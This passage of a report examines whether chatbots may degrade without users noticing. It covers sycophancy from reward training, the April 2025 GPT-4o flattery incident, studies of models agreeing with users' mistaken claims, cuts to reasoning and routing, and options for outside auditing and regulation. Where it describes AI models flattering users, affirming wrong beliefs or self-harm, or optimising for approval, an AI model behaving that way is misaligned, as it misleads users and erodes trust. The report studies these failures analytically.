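| Default placement | Yes, mostly bought | Partly, mostly through companies' own products |
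| Quality that users can't easily judge | Yes | Yes, probably more so |
| Advertising as the main income | Yes | For some owners, but not for OpenAI or Anthropic |

Competition is the biggest difference. ChatGPT has far more users than most of its rivals, but Google, Anthropic and others offer models that are about as good. In the remedies opinion, Mehta wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that none of them has a customer base near the size of Google's. That objection is weaker than it was in 2025 because ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, but Google can still show its AI to everyone who uses its search engine.

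Competition between chatbots may not protect users if all of them adopt the same kind of advertising. It also does not stop outsiders from writing pages to influence chatbots, just as it did not keep spam out of Bing.

Defaults already affect which AI tools people use. Google shows AI summaries to people who never asked for them, Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows, and Meta puts its assistant in WhatsApp. Under Mehta's ruling, Google can't require phone makers to carry only Gemini, or make a share of revenue conditional on their keeping Gemini for more than a year. But Google can still pay for placement, and the ruling doesn't bind OpenAI or Microsoft. The states in the case want the appeals court to ban Google from paying for default search placement. Otherwise, they argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according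 to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

Chatbots may also keep users in a way that search engines did not. A chatbot that draws on someone's past conversations can give more useful answers the longer that person uses it, while a rival starts without those conversations. Moving them to another company would reduce this advantage if the new chatbot could use them equally well.

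OpenAI has less reason than Google to put advertisers first, because businesses and subscribers still provide most of its income. That would change if OpenAI came anywhere near its advertising forecast for 2030. It would then face a conflict much like the one in Brin and Page's airline example, because sellers would have less reason to advertise if the chatbot always named the best product.

Users are probably even worse at judging chatbots than search engines. Someone who doubts Google can type the same words into Bing and compare two lists of sites, some of them familiar. Comparing two chatbots' answers about a medicine takes some knowledge of medicine, which the person asking usually lacks. A company could therefore make its chatbot somewhat worse and lose few customers, even if several better ones were easy to switch to.

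## How chatbot quality can fall without users noticing

A chatbot can also get worse without any advertising. If a developer trains it to win users' approval, it may learn to flatter them instead of correcting them. A developer can also save money by using less computing power on each answer. The developer can make either change in an unannounced update, and most users couldn't measure the effect.

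### How approval becomes flattery

In a common form of post-training, raters choose between two answers, A and B. A separate program, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score, *r*, that predicts these choices:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The reward model learns to score answers only from which ones raters chose, so its scores don't show whether raters liked an answer because it was right or because it was pleasant. If raters choose the more agreeable of two similar answers 60% of the time, the model scores the agreeable one about 0.4 higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well.

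Developers usually combine several such signals, and the weight given to each can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has 80% of the weight and approval has 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If correctness has only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

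In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

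The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was badly suited to finding a fault that training on thumbs-up ratings had probably made worse. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

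The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that day mention "subtle changes to the way it responds". By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay one.

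OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence of quality, as a company that needs to keep its customers will always be tempted to do. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it wanted its chatbot to flatter users. People noticed the flattery within days because it was so blatant, but a milder version might have stayed in place.

### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

The evidence that raters favour agreement is weaker than this story suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, examined three large collections of human ratings. They used a model to score how much each answer agreed with the user, then checked which answer people had chosen.

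| Collection | Chosen answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers, for Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes between two models) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters in all three collections tended to prefer agreement, but often because the user was right and a good answer should agree. Cases where the user was wrong are a better test, and the collections differ on them. When people made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like people who click a thumbs-up button in ChatGPT, because they are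 ordinary users judging answers they asked for.

Automated raters can introduce the same fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI rater that rewarded values such as "empathy" or "supportiveness". The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with a rater whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

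*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with users. In the first, 804 people read a chatbot's advice about an invented quarrel. In the second, another 800 discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering version or one that pushed back. In both experiments, people rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Those who discussed a real quarrel with the flattering version also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends.

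The same researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts in which readers had blamed the writer, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. This probably overstates the flattery somewhat, because with that selection even an honest disagreement with the readers counted as sycophancy.

People may be less fond of flattery when they want a fact or need to finish a task. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes earlier research in which users did not always trust a chatbot more when it agreed with them more. The effect depended on the task and on how the chatbot expressed its agreement. Someone who needs a working spreadsheet will soon notice a broken formula, even if the chatbot praises them, but someone who asks about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril may never find out that a reassuring answer was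 wrong.

### How often models give in

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely because researchers count different things. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Users didn't have to offer any evidence, and claiming to be an expert made almost no difference. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier test on medical and mathematical questions that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases. That figure includes models that changed a wrong answer to a right one. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

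Those tests used models that are now old. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' newer test covers 14 models and counts agreement only when the user's claim called for a correction. Its 3,298 messages were written to elicit agreement, so the results don't show how often models agree inappropriately in ordinary conversations. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Including earlier conversation with a person also raised it, even when that person wasn't the current user, while a long impersonal text lowered it slightly.

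This finding matters because chatbots now use information from past conversations. ChatGPT began drawing on free users' recent conversations in June 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta researchers' result is fairly good evidence of a broad effect. Memory, which makes a chatbot harder to leave, may therefore also make it more likely to agree with users.

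### Spending less on each answer

Models that reason before they answer tend to be more accurate but are slower and more expensive to run. A company can save money by sending some questions to a smaller model or by cutting the reasoning short. Suppose a large model gets 90% of questions right and a small one gets 80%. If the company sends 30% of questions to the small model, overall accuracy falls to 87%.

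OpenAI introduced a router, a system that chooses between models, with GPT-5 in August 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, pointed out that the router could lower costs by giving people smaller models, but would also give many free users their first answers from a reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reported that after the launch, users complained of erratic answers and some suspected deception. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing.

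The router gave free users more reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, free users' use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%. Four months later, OpenAI removed the automatic switching for users of the free and Go plans. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the change was "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat. The extra reasoning was also expensive, and a source told WIRED that the slow answers had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day.

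This is the clearest case of a company withdrawing something that improved answers, probably at least partly for commercial reasons. Free users could still choose reasoning from a menu, but hardly any had done so before the router chose it for them. But they also got a newer standard model, GPT-5.2 Instant, on the same day, and nobody has published a comparison showing whether their answers became better or worse overall.

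OpenAI has also shortened reasoning for people who did choose it. On 10 January 2026 it lowered the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that users preferred faster answers, and it lowered Standard again on 3 February. It also cut the Extended setting by mistake in January and restored it on 4 February. The first release notes entry about any of these changes is dated 4 February, so for more than three weeks people who had selected Extended got less reasoning than they had asked for, with no notice in the release notes. In July 2026 OpenAI briefly reduced reasoning again as a test while it dealt with heavy use of GPT-5.6, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026). To reduce usage, it also cut the amount of text the model could take in at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000.

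Usage limits can lower quality in the middle of a conversation. From July 2026, OpenAI switched people who used up their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant to a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which did not appear in the model menu. A month later, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for free users, with a newer small model as the default.

### Company denials and accidental faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, states that the company never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". It attributes a run of bad answers in August and September to three bugs. The first sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second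 bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes discarded the most probable next word before the model could choose it.

The account is detailed and matches users' reports, so there is little reason to doubt it. It also shows how hard it can be for a company to find a fault in its own chatbot. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

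Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two deliberate changes and a bug that affected its programming tool in the spring of 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits could make the program look frozen. Its own tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at that setting. A notice in the program told users about the change, but most kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints. Meanwhile, a bug had made the tool lose its earlier reasoning. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but scores fell by 3% on one test in a broader set run later, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

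In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be literally true, since only the tool's default effort setting had changed, not the model. The distinction makes little difference to users who keep the default. Anthropic said it made the change for speed, and that medium effort also helped people stay within their usage limits. The Decoder connected the episode to an industry-wide shortage of computing power, which would give any company a reason to prefer shorter reasoning.

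### What early studies of drift measured

The best-known study of unannounced changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, the share of prime numbers that GPT-4 correctly identified fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

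Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would therefore appear to get worse, even if it had never been able to tell the two apart. The programs failed largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test treated as errors. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, they still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the newer version no longer followed an instruction to reason step by step.

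The study therefore measured changes in behaviour much better than loss of ability. Such changes can still do harm, for instance to a business whose software expects answers in a certain form, but they don't show that a company cut quality to save money.

Few researchers have since followed the same chatbots for long. The MIT team asked election questions daily in 2024, and Full Fact asked questions daily for ten weeks. Both found that answers changed over time, but neither tested for a lasting decline in overall accuracy. Repeating an old test is also difficult because companies withdraw old versions. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models.

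### How many questions it takes to notice

Suppose an update lowers a chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 87%. Someone wants a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which are the usual standards in research. The number of questions needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

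The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. The expression in the second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the fall. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, small falls take far more questions to detect than large ones.

| Fall in accuracy | Questions needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | about 60 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
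| 90% to 87% | about 1,770 |
| 90% to 89% | about 14,750 |

A user who checked five answers a day would need almost a year with each version to detect the three-point fall, and OpenAI replaces its models more often than that. Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number needed. If 5% of the answers went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 610 questions would be enough. A company or a testing firm could easily do this, but a user would need to have saved hundreds of old answers and know which were right.

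A fall in accuracy that no single user can detect may still do a lot of harm. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one factual question a week, a fall of three percentage points would mean 36 million more wrong answers weekly.

Users can also think a chatbot has got worse when it hasn't. They may have a run of bad luck or start asking harder questions, and conclude that the company has weakened the model. Anthropic struggled to distinguish complaints about real problems from those caused by ordinary variation in 2025 and 2026, though many complaints turned out to be right.

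### Whether chatbots have got worse

There is considerable evidence that chatbots have improved. Scores on hard factual tests such as AA-Omniscience have risen steeply since 2025. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that, in its own test of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

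Companies can also save money without making answers worse. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra matches GPT-5.5 on tests of intelligence at half the price because of better engineering. Companies that can cut costs through engineering have less need to lower quality.

Competition and complaints have also led developers to correct the faults that became public. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting after about five weeks. But people had noticed those faults. Although rivals are easy to try, few users would switch over a three-point fall that they couldn't detect.

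Rising test scores also don't rule out a decline in the app, because independent testers often use the interface for businesses, which bypasses the app's router, default settings and usage limits. The Claude Code problems of 2026 did not affect that interface, so a tester using it would have reported no problems.

Nobody has shown a sustained decline in a major chatbot's quality for commercial reasons. The rising failure rates NewsGuard reported have other possible explanations. The proven declines lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and several were accidents. The removal of automatic reasoning for free users lasted longer, but it came with a better standard model. Chatbots overall have clearly improved, so Doctorow's account of decline does not yet describe the quality of their answers. But the public evidence is too thin to rule out that a company is giving its free users somewhat worse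 answers than its models can produce.

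## Which outside checks could keep chatbots trustworthy

If a company gave its free users slightly worse answers, they probably wouldn't notice, and the company would have little reason to tell them. Outsiders can look for such changes by reading what the company publishes or testing the chatbot. Laws punish some kinds of deception, and a company's owners and sources of income affect how much it could gain from deceiving people. All these checks existed in some form at the end of 2026, but most had large gaps.

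### What companies publish

System prompts are short and easy to publish. A published prompt would reveal an instruction to favour a sponsor or to avoid criticising the owner. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared nine leading AI companies using evidence up to early June 2026. Of the nine, only Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' system prompts.

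Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and phone apps since August 2024 and keeps a log of changes. The published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools and don't cover products that other businesses build on Claude.

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the unauthorised changes of February and May 2025. When Grok praised Hitler that July, xAI blamed several instructions, including one that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested making it update automatically whenever a prompt changed. In June 2026 the latest update was six months old, so readers couldn't tell whether the instructions had stayed the same or xAI had stopped publishing them.

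Even a complete prompt doesn't show what a model learned in training. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions without any instruction to do so. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that the prompt alone explained the antisemitic posts, because a small prompt change would not have pushed other companies' models that far.

Some companies also publish a behaviour specification, a document describing how they want their models to act. OpenAI's Model Spec runs to about 28,000 words and had six dated versions by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of 58 principles with a longer explanation of Claude's intended values. As of June, Meta had promised a specification, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published nothing detailed.

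A specification lets critics hold a company to its own standard. If OpenAI's Model Spec calls for balance by default and ChatGPT argues for one side unprompted, the company can't easily defend the answer as intended. Critics can also compare versions to see when a company has relaxed a rule. They still need tests to find out whether the model complies, because a specification only describes what the company wants the model to do.

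Companies disclose little about their training text. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored six companies in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI fell from second place to sixth. Companies generally scored poorly on training data in all three years. The lack of disclosure makes some kinds of slant hard to trace. Waight and colleagues could measure how much Chinese state media was in a public collection of text, but not in the private collections behind commercial models.

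A log of changes to a chatbot could help people detect a gradual decline in its answers, if companies recorded the changes that matter. OpenAI's release notes did little to reveal GPT-4o's flattery or the later cuts to reasoning time. A more useful log would date every change to the model, the system prompt, the default reasoning time and the rules for sending questions to smaller models. Outsiders would still have to measure whether the answers had got worse, but they would know which dates to compare.

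Labels on advertisements are the most common disclosure, and ChatGPT uses them. They help people recognise advertisements that the company discloses, though about half of the people in Tang's experiment overlooked labelled advertisements. The labels don't reveal hidden payments or a model's bias towards its maker's products.

George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes an attempt to compare what companies say with what they do. Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson examined the websites, technical documents and chatbots of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Only OpenAI and Google mentioned "responsible AI" or a similar term on their websites, and none of the four said who was accountable for harm their chatbots caused. In the technical documents of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, such concepts made up one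 word in 25,000. The chatbots gave vague or evasive answers about fairness and democratic values, and the researchers took this as a sign that the principles weren't part of the training.

That last inference is weak, because models are unreliable sources on how they were made. GPT-4o once identified itself as "Claude 2.0". Counting words isn't a good measure of conduct either, since a company can describe a careful test for political slant without using the phrase "responsible AI". The finding about accountability is more useful, because a person harmed by a chatbot needs to know who is responsible. Moreno and Aaronson conclude that governments that want responsible behaviour will have to require or reward it.

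### Regular tests by outsiders

Regular tests of the apps people use would catch the widest range of failures. An auditor could write a secret set of factual, political and shopping questions and ask them every month through ordinary accounts. The tests would detect a rise in errors whether it came from a bug, a cheaper model or a bad search engine. The auditor would probably miss rare failures and steering on subjects the questions didn't cover.

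The first obstacle to outside checks is that a company can change its chatbot on any day, or for only some users, so each test result applies to a particular date. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an auditor tested six chatbots every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 3.6 of the 72 tests each year would show a decline that hadn't happened. Repeating each suspicious test with new questions, and reporting only declines that appeared twice, would reduce that to 0.18 a year, or about one every five or six years. But if each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, both would detect it only 64% of the time, so the auditor would need to ask more questions in each test.

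Personalisation also makes chatbots hard to audit. Chatbots may use a person's location and past conversations, and people on different plans get different models, so a new account with no history shows only what some users see. An auditor could create several accounts with different invented histories, which multiplies the work, or ask volunteers to share real conversations, which raises privacy problems.

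Terms of use can also hinder outside audits. OpenAI's, for instance, have prohibited people from extracting ChatGPT's answers automatically, so an auditor who sends thousands of questions through the app could lose the account. Testing through the interface for businesses avoids this problem but doesn't test the app itself. A company can give auditors permission but withdraw it after a bad result. A legal right of access would make auditors more independent.

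No outsider yet runs a permanent test of this kind across all the main failures. NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false news stories, Full Fact asked its daily questions for only ten weeks, and most tests of political slant are run once. Companies' own disclosures don't make up for this. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 23 out of 30 leading AI agents, including chat products, provided no data from outside testing, and that the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Those figures concern safety rather than accuracy or slant, but they suggest that the public sees little outside testing.

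### American law

The United States already has a law against hidden advertising. The FTC, which enforces it, can act against a company whose words or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. If a booking site's chatbot recommended a sponsor's more expensive flight and hid that the airline had paid, the site would probably be breaking that law. The FTC can also demand internal documents, including system prompts, which outside researchers can't do.

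The law is less useful against a chatbot that favours a product without any payment, or that repeats its owner's political opinions. Someone also has to suspect a hidden payment before the FTC will investigate, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this law.

People can sue over false statements that damage their reputations, but this is difficult when the statements come from a chatbot. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong. Most people will never see what a chatbot tells strangers about them, so they won't know if they have a reason to sue.

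European data-protection law offers another route, because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The privacy group noyb used it in March 2025 to file a complaint for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered his children. Neither route covers a false statement about ibuprofen, though someone injured by bad advice might sue on other grounds. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of wrongful-death suits, including some against OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. If such suits succeed, sycophancy could become expensive for companies.

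### The federal order on neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. That December the White House budget office published guidance on applying it, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into its answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

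That exception makes the rule partly about disclosure, since a developer could arguably comply by showing users the political instructions it gives the model. The word "intentionally" also limits the rule, because much of the slant in chatbots seems to come from training text and raters' preferences that nobody chose for political reasons.

Agencies must ask sellers for the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training and risks, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance exempts national-security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026 the Department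 of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the guidance to purchases.

Critics object that the order defines "neutrality" to include the government's own positions, and its wording is good evidence for this. Its title refers to preventing "woke AI", and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological biases or social agendas" it is meant to exclude, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The order therefore treats one side of a political dispute as bias before anyone has tested a model.

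The December guidance is milder, mostly asking for documents and not listing correct answers to political questions. The danger is more in how officials use it. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers such officials would dislike, even accurate ones. A later administration could use the same vague principles against answers it disliked.

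The guidance applies only to what agencies buy, but it may also affect the chatbots the public uses, because training one model for everyone is cheaper than training a separate one for the government.

### European duties for large search services

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

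OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT could harm elections, public security, users' wellbeing and fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and pay for independent audits. A single false answer about a medicine wouldn't break these rules, but a pattern of false answers about how to vote might. The auditors check whether OpenAI meets its legal duties but don't publish a monthly error rate.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the EU's rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but that most people know ChatGPT through the chat, which often doesn't search. They argue that the chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues more narrowly that the decision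 covers the part that retrieves pages, not the conversational part. If so, the rules might not cover a hallucination from the model's memory, but would cover the same error in an answer based on a web search. Stan adds that classing ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI some protection from liability.

The designation could help independent auditors most. Researchers approved by regulators can request internal data to study these risks, and other researchers have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The German group AlgorithmWatch is already using the right to request internal data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

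OpenAI must also publish a searchable record of its European advertisements, including who paid for them and when they ran. Researchers could use those dates to check whether ChatGPT recommends a company more often after the company starts advertising, by comparing it with similar companies that don't.

### Income without advertising

A company that sells only subscriptions has no advertisers to please, but it still depends on subscribers, which may encourage flattery, and it can save money by running a cheaper model. Subscriptions also don't stop an owner from imposing political opinions.

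Anthropic has pledged to keep advertising out of Claude. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no advertising business in the October 2026 filing and no plan to start one. Anthropic can forgo advertising more easily than OpenAI because its growth comes mostly from business customers. The pledge protects relatively few people. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

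The pledge may not last. Google began selling advertisements despite its founders' warning, and OpenAI did so after Sam Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Those promises concerned safety, but companies can abandon other voluntary commitments too when circumstances change.

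Anthropic also owes at least $269 billion for computing power to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Rijo. But it is under little immediate pressure to sell advertising. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

### Trusts, foundations and staff

Anthropic's shareholders will struggle to force it to change course. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, through a single share held by a company they own. They keep this power however many new shares Anthropic issues, until fewer than three of them have been left in that company for 90 days. Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no vote.

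The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elects a majority of the board and is meant to limit the founders as well. But Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the arrangements before the sale of shares, notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public, so outsiders can't check exactly how secure the trustees' power is.

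Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the business. Under an earlier version of this arrangement, the nonprofit's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. After most employees threatened to leave and investors objected, Altman returned within days and most of the board lost their seats. A board's legal power may have little effect if staff and investors support the person it wants to remove.

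Trusts and foundations are better suited to checking large decisions, such as whether to sell advertising, than small ones. Trustees are unlikely to read every change to a system prompt, yet one sentence was enough to change Grok's answers. SpaceX has no comparable body to check Musk's control over Grok.

Employees are more likely than outsiders to know about a hidden instruction or a secret deal with an advertiser. A California law protects AI workers who report serious dangers to public health or safety, but it might not cover reports of slanted answers or undisclosed payments. Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking out. According to the Future of Life Institute, the former Meta director Sarah Wynn-Williams faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks a ruling that bars her from criticising the company.

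### Open and publicly funded models

Anyone can download an open model and keep a copy, so its owner can't quietly make that copy worse or add advertising to it. Researchers can also test it as often as they like. But a website that offers the model can add its own instructions, and the model keeps whatever its developer trained into it. DeepSeek's models are open, for instance, but they avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

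Switzerland's public universities went further in September 2025 by releasing Apertus, an open model with documented training data. Researchers can search that data for the source of a slant, which they can't do with ChatGPT. But Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, and a government could put pressure on a model it funds. Like a public broadcaster, such a model would need legal protection against interference by ministers as well as funding.

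In the table, "yes" means a well-run version of the check would usually catch or prevent the failure, and "partly" means it would do so only in some cases.

| Check | Error | Political slant | Owner steering | Paid influence | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Behaviour specifications | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
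| Change logs | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Labels on paid content | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Regular outside tests of the app | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| US advertising law | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Lawsuits over false or harmful answers | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| US federal purchasing rules | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| EU duties for large search services | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
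| Income without advertising | No | No | No | Yes, while it lasts | No |
| Trusts and foundations | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Protection for employees who speak out | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Open models that users run themselves | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
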